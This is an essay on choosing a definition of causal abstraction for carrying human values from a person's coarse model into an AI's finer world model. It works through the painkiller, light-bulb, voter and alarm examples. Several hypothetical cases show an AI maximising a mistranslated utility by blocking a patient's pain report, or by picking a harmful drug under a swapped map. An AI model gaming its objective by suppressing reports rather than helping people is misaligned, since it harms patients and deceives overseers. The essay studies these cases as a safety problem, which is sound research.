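# Choosing a definition of causal abstraction for carrying human values into an AI's world model

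## Human values, world models and the notation of causal models

Causal abstraction is the mathematics of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. Physicists can correctly predict that heating a sealed gas raises its pressure without tracking the roughly 10²² molecules in each litre. Other summaries fail. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some experiments that raised it through diet found more heart disease and others found less. Total cholesterol is the sum of two substances, LDL and HDL. On the current consensus, LDL harms the heart and HDL protects it, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which one is raised. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses both cases to motivate a formal definition of a correct summary. Other researchers have since proposed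 rival definitions, most of them stricter.

The same question comes up when an AI system has to act on what a person values. People state their values in coarse terms, such as pain, health, or whether a friend is happy. The AI may plan with a much finer model of the same situation, in which no variable has any of those names. Someone then has to decide which fine-grained states count as "pain", and a definition of causal abstraction provides a test for proposed answers. A poorly chosen definition can be weak enough to accept absurd translations or strict enough to reject sensible ones. Researchers developed these definitions for science and statistics and have hardly ever applied them to human values, so much of the connection has to come from working through small cases by hand.

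### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) states the difficulty for an idealised person who has a causal model of the world and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The person picks the action with the highest expected utility. Most variables in such a model are latent, meaning that the person infers them from the senses and never observes them directly. Trees and other people's moods are latent in this sense. The utility function takes the true values of these latent variables as its inputs, whatever the person believes about them. For example, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily. They want this to be true, even though they may never learn whether it is.

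An AI helper that plans with the person's world model inherits that model's mistakes and predicts badly. If it plans with a better model instead, the inputs to the person's utility function may not exist in that model. Wentworth's extreme example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables in the AI's model, if any, correspond to the person's latent variables, and to define "correspond".

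Wentworth gives an example of what goes wrong without an answer. An AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks the person to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that the pictures mostly leave out. The person ranks that world as high as the others, and marks down only the worlds where news footage shows mass graves. The AI concludes that the person objects to the footage. It has learned a function of the person's estimates of the world, but the person cares about what is being estimated.

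In a review posted under Wentworth's essay, Vanessa Kosoy restates the problem as translating a utility function from the user's model into the AI's. Kosoy points out that de Blanc had asked nearly the same question about a single agent that changes its own ontology. Kosoy also sketches a formal answer in which each candidate model of the world comes with a map from its states to the states of the user's model, and the reward of a state is the user's reward for the state it maps to.

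Demski's follow-up essay, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates this mismatch of ontologies from problems that often accompany it: people cannot fully compute their own values, their behaviour does not determine those values, and manipulating people may be easier for an AI than serving them. Causal abstraction bears directly on the mismatch and at most indirectly on the other problems. In Demski's example, people think of depression as one hidden condition, while an AI has a detailed model of many symptoms that reinforce one another but no variable for the condition. The AI should not end up with the goal "convince humans depression has been cured".

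Demski doubts, though, that translation is the right target. There may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of using the best bad one. And what matters to the person is whether the AI's estimates track the hidden variable by the person's own standards of accuracy, which need not involve a translation between models. Wentworth replied that a general method for finding correspondences probably exists, provided that it may sometimes return an error. A later paper, *Natural Latents* (2025), works in that direction. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions on a latent variable to guarantee that it carries over between agents with different models, and adds that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which variables. Demski's worry about bad translations is, if anything, a reason to want a definition of abstraction, since a definition can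 be used to show that no acceptable map exists. The worry about the person's own standards is harder to meet, because none of the definitions takes into account what a person would endorse on reflection.

### Whether an AI has a world model to translate into

The phrase "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that researchers use it for predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, and notes that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing a world model implicitly. Causal abstraction needs a model that predicts what would happen under interventions, including interventions nobody has carried out.

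There is a mathematical argument that capable agents have something close to this. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that anyone can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that handles a wide range of multi-step goals. The method poses either-or goals. The agent may succeed by trying some action in some state n times and getting a given result at most k times, or by getting it more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of the two. The value of k at which the agent switches sides reveals how likely the result is. Suppose that on goals with up to n steps the agent succeeds at least (1−δ) times as often as the best possible agent. Then the error in the reconstructed value of a probability p is at most

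√( 2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 when n is 100 and about 0.024 when n is 1,000. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover anything useful from agents that pursue only immediate results. The theorem assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent observes it in full, and that the agent never randomises. Cifuentes (2026) removed the last two assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, but the reconstruction is less accurate for agents that randomise. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) reaches a causal version of the conclusion, that an agent that solves a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process generating its data.

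These theorems show that someone could use the agent's behaviour to extract a model defined over a given set of states. They don't establish which variables the AI uses internally, or whether it consults anything like an explicit model when it plans. Saying that the AI plans with a detailed causal model is therefore an idealisation, though a reasonable one for stating the problem.

### Causal models

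A structural causal model, in the version that Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, use, has two sorts of variable. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Endogenous variables each have an equation that gives their value in terms of other variables. Rubenstein and colleagues offer a room with a window and two light bulbs:

- B1 = E1 (bulb 1 is on or off)
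- B2 = E2 (bulb 2 is on or off)
- L = B1 or B2 or E3 (there is light in the room)

Here E1, E2 and E3 are exogenous, and E3 can stand for daylight. A *context* is one complete setting of the exogenous variables, for example E1 = 1, E2 = 0, E3 = 0. If the equations contain no loops, the context determines the values of all the other variables. In this example, bulb 1 is on, bulb 2 is off and the room is lit.

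An *intervention* sets chosen variables to fixed values and cuts them off from their usual causes. For example, the intervention written do(B1=0) replaces the equation B1 = E1 with B1 = 0, which in the real room might mean unscrewing the bulb. In the context just given, do(B1=0) leaves the room dark. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Someone who sees a dark room can infer that both bulbs are off, but do(L=0), which might mean blacking out the whole room, doesn't change the bulbs. The symbol ∅ stands for the empty intervention, and M(u, i) for the state that model M reaches in context u under intervention i.

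A model also comes with a set of *allowed interventions*, the ones that matter for the modeller's purpose. In the light-bulb room, the occupant can remove bulbs but cannot reach the switch, so the set contains ∅, do(B1=0), do(B2=0) and do(B1=0, B2=0). Two models have to agree only on allowed interventions, so shrinking the set makes agreement easier.

Finally, with a probability distribution over contexts, we can use the model to forecast the effect of each intervention. If each E is a fair coin flip, the room is lit with probability 7/8. That probability falls to 3/4 under do(B1=0), and to 1/2 under an intervention that sets both bulbs to 0.

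### Maps between a fine model and a coarse one

The *fine model* is the AI's detailed causal model, and the *coarse model* is the person's simpler one. The papers call them the low-level and high-level models. Two maps connect the models.

The *state map* τ turns each state of the fine model into a state of the coarse model. Someone who cares only about how many bulbs are lit could use τ(b1, b2, l) = (N, l), where N = b1 + b2. The state map also turns a probability distribution over fine states into one over coarse states, called the *pushforward*, which gives each coarse state the total probability of the fine states that τ sends to it. In the room, N is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, because two settings of the bulbs give N = 1.

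The *intervention map* ω turns interventions on the fine model into interventions on the coarse one. Taking out both bulbs becomes do(N=0). Taking out only bulb 1 has no coarse counterpart, because it leaves N at 0 or 1 with equal probability and no setting of N or L has that effect. A modeller who keeps the bulb count as a coarse variable has to drop that intervention from the allowed set.

With both maps in hand, there are two ways to forecast the coarse result of a fine intervention i. One is to run the fine model and translate the outcome with τ. The other is to translate the intervention with ω and run the coarse model. The coarse model is a correct summary when both routes end in the same place:

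τ(Pr_fine under i) = Pr_coarse under ω(i), for every allowed i.

Almost all the disagreement is about the conditions around this equation. Rubenstein and colleagues call a coarse model that satisfies it an exact transformation. Beckers and Halpern define a series of increasingly strict versions: uniform transformation, τ-abstraction, strong abstraction and constructive abstraction. Other work relaxes the requirement again, as distributed or approximate abstraction. Papers also differ in how they treat the two maps. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) lets both maps be undefined for some inputs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) has the modeller supply the map on interventions separately, and contrasts this with Beckers and Halpern, who derive ω from τ.

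### The painkiller example

A small invented case is enough to put values into this notation. The fine model describes a patient with six variables, each 0 or 1. Two drugs D1 and D2, an injury J and a report-blocker K each copy their own exogenous variable. The blocker is anything that stops the patient from complaining, such as a broken call button. The other two variables have proper equations:

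- pain signal: S = J and not (D1 or D2)
- pain report: R = S and not K

The person's coarse model has three variables: treatment T, injury J and pain P, with P = J ∧ ¬T. The utility function is −10P − T, so pain lowers utility by 10 and treatment lowers it by 1.

Any state map must define T, J and P in terms of the fine model. T is (D1 or D2) and J stays the same, but P has two candidate definitions. In the *signal map*, "pain" means the pain signal, so P = S. In the *report map*, it means the pain report, so P = R. As long as nothing blocks a report, S and R have the same value, and a person watching the patient could not tell which of them the word referred to.

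The *carried-over utility* is the person's utility function applied to fine states after the state map, U(τ(state)), which is Kosoy's composition in causal dress. Take the context in which the patient has an injury and the other exogenous variables are 0:

| AI's action | S | R | Utility with signal map | Utility with report map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ (do nothing) | 1 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| do(D1=1) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
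| do(K=1) | 1 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| do(D1=1, K=1) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The AI gives the drug under the signal map, but under the report map it blocks the report and leaves the patient in pain. Making the AI uncertain about the injury does not correct this. If the patient has an injury with probability q, the AI averages over contexts. Under the signal map, the drug scores −1 and doing nothing scores −10q, so the drug is better whenever q exceeds 0.1. Under the report map, do(K=1) scores 0 for every q, and no action can score higher.

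Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, draw a closely related distinction for human feedback. They score a whole course of events by its features, weighting each feature by how much the person likes it. One function gives the features that are present, and another gives the features the evaluator believes are present. In one of their cases, the evaluator misses a vulnerability in a block of code, so the feedback is compatible with a scoring rule that rewards vulnerabilities. The signal map resembles their function for true features, and the report map resembles their function for believed ones. The match is loose, since a report is an event in the world and a belief is a state of the evaluator. Lang and Forré first assume that both functions are known, and later require only a model rich enough to represent the person's true one. In the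 painkiller case, the function for true features is missing.

### What an abstraction is needed for

The numbers in the table came from the fine model, a state map and the utility function. The calculation did not use the coarse equation P = J and not T. Once someone supplies a state map, the carried-over utility has a value on each of the 64 conceivable fine states, and the AI needs only its own model to rank its actions by that utility. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on whether the coarse model is an abstraction of the fine one under any definition, although the definition matters for other reasons.

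The most pressing problem is that the state map may be wrong, as the report map is. We can use the coarse equations to catch this error. Blocking the report changes neither T nor J, so it should change nothing in the coarse model, and an untreated, injured patient should still be in pain. Under the signal map, the patient is. Under the report map, the patient is not in pain, which the coarse model rules out unless somebody intervenes on P directly, so the report map fails. But the test exposes this failure only if it includes a case with K = 1. If K is 0 in every context with positive probability and no allowed intervention changes K, both maps pass, and the AI may still discover the blocker later. How useful a definition is for filtering out wrong maps therefore depends on which cases it requires the test to include.

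Even a strict filter is limited because it compares a state map only with the person's causal beliefs. If a reflex in the spinal cord fired exactly when the pain signal did, under every intervention in the test, a map that identified "pain" with the reflex would also pass.

People also need their own predictions to stay valid, so that they can check what an AI proposes. In the coarse model, do(T=1) leads to P = 0, and this holds in the fine model whichever drug the AI uses. Now suppose that D2 is inert, so that S = J and not D1. Both drugs still count as treatment, but only D1 works, so the prediction "treated, therefore no pain" is sometimes false. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) shows that when two fine interventions map to the same coarse one and behave differently, no coarse model can be consistent with both. Total cholesterol had the same defect. The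 carried-over utility still ranks the drugs correctly, giving an injured patient −1 under D1 and −11 under D2, so the AI picks D1. But a person who approved "treatment" based on the coarse model did so without knowing its effect. How bad this is depends on how much people must rely on checking plans themselves. In the discussion under Wentworth's essay, Demski argues that it matters a good deal, because a person can have reason to distrust a plan that rests on beliefs they do not share, even when the AI has their utility function exactly right.

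Lastly, some values refer to what would have happened. A person may mind avoidable pain more than unavoidable pain, where "avoidable" means that P is 1 and would have been 0 had T been 1. A state map translates only the state that occurred, so to evaluate the alternative in the fine model, someone has to decide which fine intervention do(T=1) stands for: D1 alone, D2 alone, or both. In the original example all three abolish the pain signal, so the coarse model is right whichever is chosen. If D2 is inert, the choice matters, because D2 alone leaves the pain signal in place. Rubenstein and colleagues left counterfactual reasoning for later work. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) proposes giving each coarse intervention a probability distribution over the fine interventions it might stand for, and computing the coarse counterfactual from the fine model. In the inert-D2 case, equal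 weights on the three candidates give a probability of 2/3 that an untreated patient's pain would have been avoidable. For a doctor who only ever prescribes D2, all the weight would go on D2 alone, and the probability would be 0.

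## Exact transformations

The earliest definition compares only probabilities. For a given state map τ, Rubenstein and colleagues require some intervention map ω that satisfies the equation already given, τ(Pr_fine under i) = Pr_coarse under ω(i) for every allowed i, and meets two further conditions:

- ω is surjective, meaning that every allowed coarse intervention is the counterpart of at least one allowed fine one.
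- ω preserves order. If j does everything that i does, and perhaps more, then ω(j) does everything that ω(i) does, and perhaps more.

Surjectivity ensures that each coarse intervention corresponds to something someone could do. If a person's model allows do(T=1), at least one fine intervention must count as treatment. Several fine interventions may map to the same coarse one, as the two painkillers do; otherwise, the coarse model could hardly be simpler than the fine one. The definition does not require τ to be surjective, so some coarse states may have no corresponding fine state.

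Researchers still use this definition. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* adopts it, as does *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025), which measures error as the mismatch between the two sides of the equation.

### Why order matters

The order that ω must preserve reflects which interventions can follow which. Someone can take out bulb 1 and later take out bulb 2 as well, so do(B1=0) comes before do(B1=0, B2=0). Rubenstein and colleagues consider preserving this order one of their core ideas and give two examples of what goes wrong without it. Both examples are easier to follow if we imagine an investor with two assets whose coarse model contains only the total return.

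Suppose asset 2 is a hedge that always gains what asset 1 loses, so the total return is always 0. If the investor sells the hedge, the total varies as asset 1 does, and if the investor sells both, it is 0 again. Now take a coarse model in which the total varies as asset 1 does unless there is an intervention. The probabilities match if leaving the portfolio alone corresponds to do(total=0) in the coarse model and selling the hedge corresponds to no intervention. The coarse model then represents the untouched portfolio as the result of an intervention.

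Requiring only that doing nothing corresponds to doing nothing still allows the coarse model to misrepresent a sequence of interventions. If asset 1 always returns 1 and asset 2's return varies, selling asset 2 fixes the total at 1, and selling both fixes it at 0. The investor can sell asset 2 first and asset 1 later, but in the coarse model do(total=0) conflicts with do(total=1), so the second sale appears to undo the first. This would matter to a person who approves an AI's plan one step at a time, because they would see a continuation of the plan as a reversal.

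### Three intended uses

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that three common ways of simplifying a model can be exact.

**Dropping variables.** A modeller can always drop a variable that has no effects on the others. In the painkiller example, the report R causes nothing, so the modeller can drop it. The blocker K then has no remaining effects and can be dropped too. The remaining model, with D1, D2, J and S, gives the same forecasts for those four variables as before, whatever anyone does to K. If a model has no loops, the modeller can also drop a variable that does have effects, provided that no allowed intervention sets it. The modeller does this by substituting its equation into those of the variables it affects. Its noise may then enter several equations, which is why the definition lets exogenous variables depend on one another.

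**Aggregating variables.** Take n causes and m effects, where each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise. The coarse model keeps only the average cause and the average effect, and the allowed interventions set all the causes, all the effects, or both. The transformation is exact if every cause has the same total influence a, summed over the effects. The coarse equation is then

average effect = (an/m) × average cause + average noise.

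The original paper misprints the coefficient as a/m; Beckers and Halpern give it correctly. Suppose one unit of drug 1 lowers three symptoms by 2, 1 and 0 points, and one unit of drug 2 lowers them by 0, 1 and 2. Each drug has a total influence of −3, so the coefficient is −3 × 2/3 = −2. One unit of either drug alone makes the average dose 0.5 and lowers the average symptom by 1 point, as the equation predicts. This model is enough for a person who cares about average severity, but not for one who cares about the worst symptom, because it has no variable for that.

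Total cholesterol fails this condition. When one summary fails, a different one sometimes works. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) gives an example in which X1 raises Y1 by 3, while X2 raises Y1 and Y2 by 1 each. The sum Y1 + Y2 does not work, because X1 raises it by 3 and X2 raises it by 2. Counting Y2 twice makes both effects 3, so Y1 + 2Y2 depends only on X1 + X2 and noise.

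**Moving from dynamics to equilibrium.** The fine model follows a linear process through time, and the coarse model describes only where it settles. Suppose tomorrow's pain is half of today's sleeplessness plus 3, and tomorrow's sleeplessness is half of today's pain. From any starting point, pain approaches 4 and sleeplessness approaches 2. The coarse model has the equations P = S/2 + 3 and S = P/2. These form a loop, although the day-by-day process has none. If a pill holds sleeplessness at 0 permanently, both models give a final pain level of 3. The theorem requires that the noise stay constant over time and that each step bring any two states closer together. The state map sends a whole history to its limit, so pain before the process settles has no effect on the carried-over utility.

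Rubenstein and colleagues emphasise that these results depend on the lists of allowed interventions. Like taking out a single bulb, setting the dose of one drug while the other varies has no coarse counterpart. An intervention that switches a variable back and forth forever also has no coarse counterpart, because the process never settles.

### The 99 voters

Beckers and Halpern illustrate the definition with a vote on a proposition. The fine model has 99 voters, two advertisements that the campaign can run, and the total number of votes in favour. Each voter has an exogenous variable that determines how they vote under each combination of advertisements. The coarse model sorts the voters into three groups of 33, such as older wealthy voters or young singles. Its only voting data are the number of yes votes in each group and which side won. The allowed interventions set one or both advertisements,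 and ω leaves these interventions unchanged.

The coarse model has one exogenous variable per group, which records how many members would vote yes under each of the four combinations of advertisements. In one context, for example, the groups would cast 15, 17 and 14 yes votes with no advertising, and 20, 17 and 14 if only the first advertisement runs. The proposition fails with 46 votes in the first case and passes with 51 in the second. Looking up the three group totals and adding them gives the same result as counting the 99 individual votes. This holds in every context, so the two models also give the same probabilities.

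The example would no longer work if it allowed forcing voter 3 to vote yes, because that leaves the group's count uncertain. An AI that could bribe voter 3 would therefore have an option that the coarse model cannot describe.

In the example, members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities, which makes the grouping sensible. But the construction doesn't use this fact. Three groups chosen at random would also pass, so passing does not show that a grouping is natural.

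### Unrelated models and missing links

Much worse groupings can also satisfy the definition. Beckers and Halpern show that any two models can be made exact transformations of each other. Suppose the models of the painkiller patient and the room with two light bulbs each give probability 1 to a single context, say an injured, untreated patient and a room with only bulb 1 on, and allow only the empty intervention. If τ maps every state of the patient to "bulb 1 on, bulb 2 off, room lit", the one required equation holds, so the room is an exact transformation of the patient. A similar map in the other direction makes the patient an exact transformation of the room. If someone's utility depended on the lighting, carrying it over through τ would give every state of the patient the same utility, and an AI using it would be indifferent between all its actions.

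Beckers and Halpern trace the problem to the coarse states that no allowed intervention produces with positive probability. The definition does not constrain how the coarse model behaves in those states, which include nearly all coarse states when there are few contexts and few interventions.

Allowing more interventions doesn't always rule out a wrong coarse model. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) shows this with an alarm that is meant to ring if there is an earthquake or smoke. Noise reverses the result half of the time. Earthquake and smoke each have probability 1/2, and the coarse model merges them into one variable, "disaster", with probability 3/4. In one version of the coarse model, disaster affects the alarm as it should, while in a rival version it has no effect and the alarm rings at random half of the time. Both versions are exact transformations because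 the alarm rings with probability 1/2 whenever no intervention sets it. This holds even when the allowed interventions include setting the alarm, setting earthquake and smoke together, and causing either one alone.

It is debatable how bad this is. The rival model gives correct forecasts to anyone who knows only the probabilities. But someone who learns that the noise is absent in a particular building needs the missing link, because the alarm in that building rings exactly when there is a disaster.

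If only the empty intervention is allowed, the meanings of the variables can change as well. The eight fine states are equally probable, and the four coarse states have probabilities 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. A map is therefore exact if it sends three fine states to each of the first two coarse states and one to each of the last two. There are 1,120 such maps. Xia and Bareinboim mention one in which "disaster" means that there is no earthquake or the alarm is ringing, and "alarm" means smoke.

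### Swapping "well" and "unwell"

Rubenstein and colleagues do not discuss utilities, but their equation has an immediate consequence for them. If two distributions over coarse states are equal, they give the same expected utility. So for every allowed intervention i,

expected carried-over utility under i = expected utility in the coarse model under ω(i).

An AI that chooses only among allowed interventions and knows only the given distribution over contexts will therefore assign each option the value it has in the person's own model, provided that ω matches options correctly. This is no longer guaranteed once the AI learns something beyond that distribution or finds an option outside the allowed set.

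In a small invented example, patients are of type 0 or type 1 with equal probability, and there are two drugs, drug 0 and drug 1. A patient becomes well if the drug's number matches their type and stays unwell otherwise. By default, a coin flip decides which drug the patient gets. The person's coarse model contains the drug and the patient's condition, with a hidden coin flip in place of the patient's type. The person assigns utility 10 to "well" and −10 to "unwell". The allowed interventions are to do nothing, to give drug 0 and to give drug 1.

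Under each of them, the patient is well with probability 1/2. Consider a state map that leaves the drug alone but translates well as "unwell" and unwell as "well". It produces the same probabilities as the correct map, so it is exact too. Both maps give every option an expected utility of 0, and up to this point the swap does no harm. Then the AI runs a genetic test and finds that the patient is type 1:

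| AI's action | Patient | Utility with correct map | Utility with swapped map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give drug 0 | unwell | −10 | 10 |
| Give drug 1 | well | 10 | −10 |

The AI with the swapped map now picks the harmful drug every time. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model. That gap may be minor for a scientist, who usually knows what the variables stand for, but it is most of the problem when the aim is to find out what "well" refers to.

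### How far richer interventions help

The most serious counterexamples to the definition use lists of interventions that no sensible modeller would choose. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that the modeller must specify the interventions carefully, and adding one well-chosen intervention can be enough to rule out a bad map. Suppose both models also contain a poison, absent by default, that makes every patient unwell, and both lists include giving it. The swapped map counts every poisoned patient as "well", but no allowed coarse intervention leads to a patient who is poisoned and well, so the map fails.

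Buchholz and colleagues argue that the criticism from Beckers and Halpern does not apply to their framework, which describes a causal system directly by the probabilities that follow each intervention. They require agreement for all interventions on the coarse variables, including settings that would have probability zero if nobody intervened, which rules out the trick with the patient and the light bulbs. However, their argument defends a stricter definition, and even that definition would not restore the alarm's missing link, because the probabilities after each intervention are the same with or without that link.

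A richer list of interventions can also fail to exclude the swapped map, because exactness only requires that some intervention map ω exist. Suppose the two-drug example, without the poison, also includes a sure cure and its opposite, which set the patient's condition directly. The swapped map is still exact if ω sends the cure to do(condition = unwell). The AI then goes wrong even without a genetic test, because the cure has an expected utility of −10. To exclude this map, someone has to decide beforehand that the cure counts as making the patient well.

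Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, find a similar difficulty in testing a single causal model. In their dialogue, Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts what will happen to A if Omar sets B to 5. When Omar gets B = 5 but A doesn't match her prediction, Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. She accepts an attempt as an intervention on B alone only if the outcome matches her prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if interventions are identified in this circular way, every causal model that fits the observed distribution counts as valid, so no experiment can refute it. A tester who may choose ω after seeing the results has some of the same freedom. A test of a translation of "well" therefore doesn't mean much unless the person says in advance what at least some of the AI's actions amount to in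 their own terms.

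## Requiring agreement under every probability distribution

Exactness compares two models under a single distribution over contexts. The alarm model without its causal link passes that test only because noise reverses the alarm exactly half the time, which hides the effect of a disaster. Beckers and Halpern respond by letting the distribution vary. For given maps τ and ω, the coarse model is a *uniform transformation* of the fine one if, for every distribution over the fine model's contexts, some distribution over the coarse model's contexts makes the transformation exact. The equations and the two maps stay fixed, and only the coarse distribution can be chosen to fit the fine one.

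The coarse alarm model without the link from disaster to alarm now fails. Under the distribution in which the noise never occurs, the alarm in the fine model rings if someone causes an earthquake and smoke, and stays silent if someone prevents both. In the coarse model, a disaster has no effect on the alarm, so the alarm rings with the same probability in both cases, whatever distribution we give its noise.

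### Agreement context by context

Nobody could check infinitely many distributions one at a time. Beckers and Halpern prove that a transformation is uniform exactly when there is a function τ_U from fine contexts to coarse contexts, a *context map*, such that

τ(M_fine(u, i)) = M_coarse(τ_U(u), ω(i)), for every fine context u and every allowed i.

This condition contains no probabilities. In the example of the 99 voters, τ_U adds up the individual patterns of response to the advertisements within each group.

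A uniform transformation must have a context map. For any fine context u, the definition covers the distribution that gives u probability 1. Under that distribution nothing in the fine model is random, so each allowed intervention i leads to a single state, which τ sends to a single coarse state. By uniformity, there is one coarse distribution under which every ω(i) leads to the matching coarse state with probability 1. Any coarse context with positive probability under that distribution must give the matching state for every allowed intervention, so it can serve as τ_U(u). (If the coarse contexts form a continuum, perhaps none has positive probability, and the proof then needs the set of allowed interventions to be countable.) Conversely, a context map turns any distribution over fine contexts into one over coarse contexts. Because the two models agree in each context, they also agree on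 probabilities under these distributions.

Requiring agreement under every distribution is strict because it includes distributions concentrated on one context. Under these, errors in different contexts cannot cancel out the way the rival model's errors do in the alarm example. These distributions can also give full weight to contexts that normally have probability zero.

The stronger requirement, as Beckers and Halpern state it, does not exclude their pair of unrelated models, although they write that it does. Suppose again that τ sends every state of the painkiller patient to "bulb 1 on, bulb 2 off, room lit", and that the empty intervention is the only one allowed. Then a context map that sends every patient to the room with only bulb 1 on satisfies the equation in all contexts. To exclude such maps, one must either allow more interventions or require every coarse state to correspond to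 some fine state, as the next definition does.

### The painkiller patient with a broken call button

An AI can make a rare situation common. In the painkiller example, perhaps nobody has ever had a reason to disable a call button, so K = 1 has probability zero. If the allowed interventions are doing nothing, giving drug 1, and withholding both drugs, then the signal map and the report map are both exact.

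The uniform test also covers the context with an injury, no drug and K = 1. In that context the report map gives P = 0, but the coarse model requires P = 1 for an untreated, injured patient. The report map is therefore not uniform. The signal map is uniform because a context map that keeps J and sets T to (D1 or D2) works in all 16 fine contexts.

If nobody intervenes, the report map fails in only one of those 16 contexts. An exact test would miss that failure until K = 1 had positive probability in untreated, injured patients, which might happen only after the AI started to act.

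The uniform test detects the error even though do(K=1) is not an allowed intervention. K copies its own exogenous variable, so a context in which the button is already broken leads to the same state as breaking it. Checking every context therefore covers unlisted interventions on variables like K, but not interventions on variables with causes inside the model. For example, a nerve block that sets S to 0 in an untreated, injured patient produces a state that none of the 16 contexts produces without an intervention.

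Xia and Bareinboim are less strict about contexts with probability zero. They define agreement between models in terms of probabilities, including those of counterfactuals. They show that full agreement of this kind is equivalent to the strictest of Beckers and Halpern's definitions except for differences in the exogenous variables, such as fine contexts with total probability zero. They call the two concepts equivalent in practice because nobody observes the exogenous variables. This is reasonable for a scientist who studies a fixed population. But when K = 1 has probability zero, the report map also passes their test, and the contexts they ignore are the ones with a broken call button. Ignoring such contexts is unsafe if an AI can change which contexts have probability zero.

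### Noise in the person's model

The report map failed because the person's model had no room for an untreated, injured patient without pain. Many people would leave some room. Someone who thinks that pain sometimes lapses by itself might use the equation

P = J and not T and not W,

where W is an exogenous noise term that equals 1 when the pain lapses. The signal map still passes, with W = 0 in every context. But the report map now passes too, with a context map that sets W = K. The formula for P then matches the formula for R in all 16 contexts and under all three allowed interventions. The noise term has absorbed the broken call button, and in the person's terms the patient's pain has lapsed.

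A worse map, under which nobody is ever in pain, is also uniform, with W = 1 everywhere. If the noise could fully determine how P responds to J and T, a map under which "pain" means "the call button is broken" would be uniform too. The noise would set P to 1 in contexts where the button is broken and to 0 in the others, regardless of injury or treatment.

The strength of the uniform requirement therefore depends on how limited the coarse model's noise is. In one respect it is weaker than a test of exactness against a person's complete model, because the coarse distribution can vary. In the alarm example with only the empty intervention allowed, 1,120 maps were exact, but all 65,536 possible maps from the eight fine states to the four coarse ones are uniform. This is because, for each fine context, we can pick a coarse context that produces the state the map assigns.

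Swapping "well" and "unwell" in the two-drug example also satisfies this requirement, because the person's model has a hidden coin flip in place of the patient's type. The models agree in every context whether the map sets the coin equal to the patient's type, as the correct map does, or to the opposite type, as the swapped map does. If the person's model included the type as an ordinary variable, and the state map carried it over unchanged, the swap would fail.

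Researchers sometimes deliberately treat lost information as noise. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* gives an example with two cheap insurance plans, where insurers approve 90% of claims under one and 10% under the other. Customers with cheap plans are split equally between the two. A coarse model that contains only the category "cheap" can treat the difference between the plans as noise and predict that insurers approve half of these customers' claims. This is correct for the existing mix of customers. If an AI moved all of them to the worse plan, approvals would fall to 10%, although in the coarse model they would all still have a cheap plan.

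One of two ways to limit the noise is to allow more interventions and settle in advance what they mean. Suppose we allow do(K=1) and say that it corresponds to doing nothing in the coarse model, since breaking a button neither treats nor injures anyone. For an untreated, injured patient with a working button, the report map sets P to 1 if the AI does nothing and 0 if it breaks the button. Both options correspond to the same coarse intervention in the same coarse context, so W would have to be both 1 and 0. The report map therefore fails again, and the signal map still passes. This matches what the person believes, because someone who thinks pain sometimes lapses doesn't think that breaking a call button makes it lapse.

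The other way is to limit how often the noise occurs. The person might say that pain lapses in at most 5% of untreated injuries. But this limit can't be combined with a test under every distribution. Suppose pain really does lapse in 3% of patients in the fine model. One of the tested distributions gives probability 1 to such a patient, and under it even the signal map needs W = 1 with certainty, which exceeds the 5% limit. A belief about frequencies can only be tested on distributions that describe a population.

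### When one bizarre context is enough to fail

The person's mistakes create a similar problem. Suppose the fine model also includes a mutation G that makes both drugs useless, and that nobody alive has it. In a context with an injury, a drug and G = 1, the pain signal stays on. In the person's original model, treated patients feel no pain, so the signal map fails the uniform test. The report map already failed, so a mutation that nobody has leaves the person with no acceptable translation of "pain".

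A pass-or-fail test also doesn't show why a map failed. The report map failed because it assigned the word the wrong meaning, while the signal map failed because the person was wrong about pharmacology. The more detailed the AI's model, the more contexts it will contain in which people's causal beliefs fail, since for almost any everyday concept, some arrangement of atoms probably breaks the causal rules that people associate with it.

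*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) raises a related objection to judging an abstraction by its worst case, which is that abstractions are often meant to leave out rare boundary cases. For example, people take the ideal gas law to refer only to gases at equilibrium. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* raises the practical objection that learning a uniform transformation would require data from infinitely many distributions, some of which nobody can obtain. This objection is weaker when the AI already has an explicit fine model, since the theorem reduces the task to checking contexts. There may still be far too many contexts to check, since 40 binary exogenous variables give about a trillion.

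The counterargument is that a context that seems bizarre now can later become part of an efficient plan. A disabled call button was as unheard of as the mutation in these examples, but an AI that searches for ways to raise the carried-over utility has a reason to find contexts like the disabled button. A test that excludes everything unusual would miss them.

### Distributions that the AI's policies can produce

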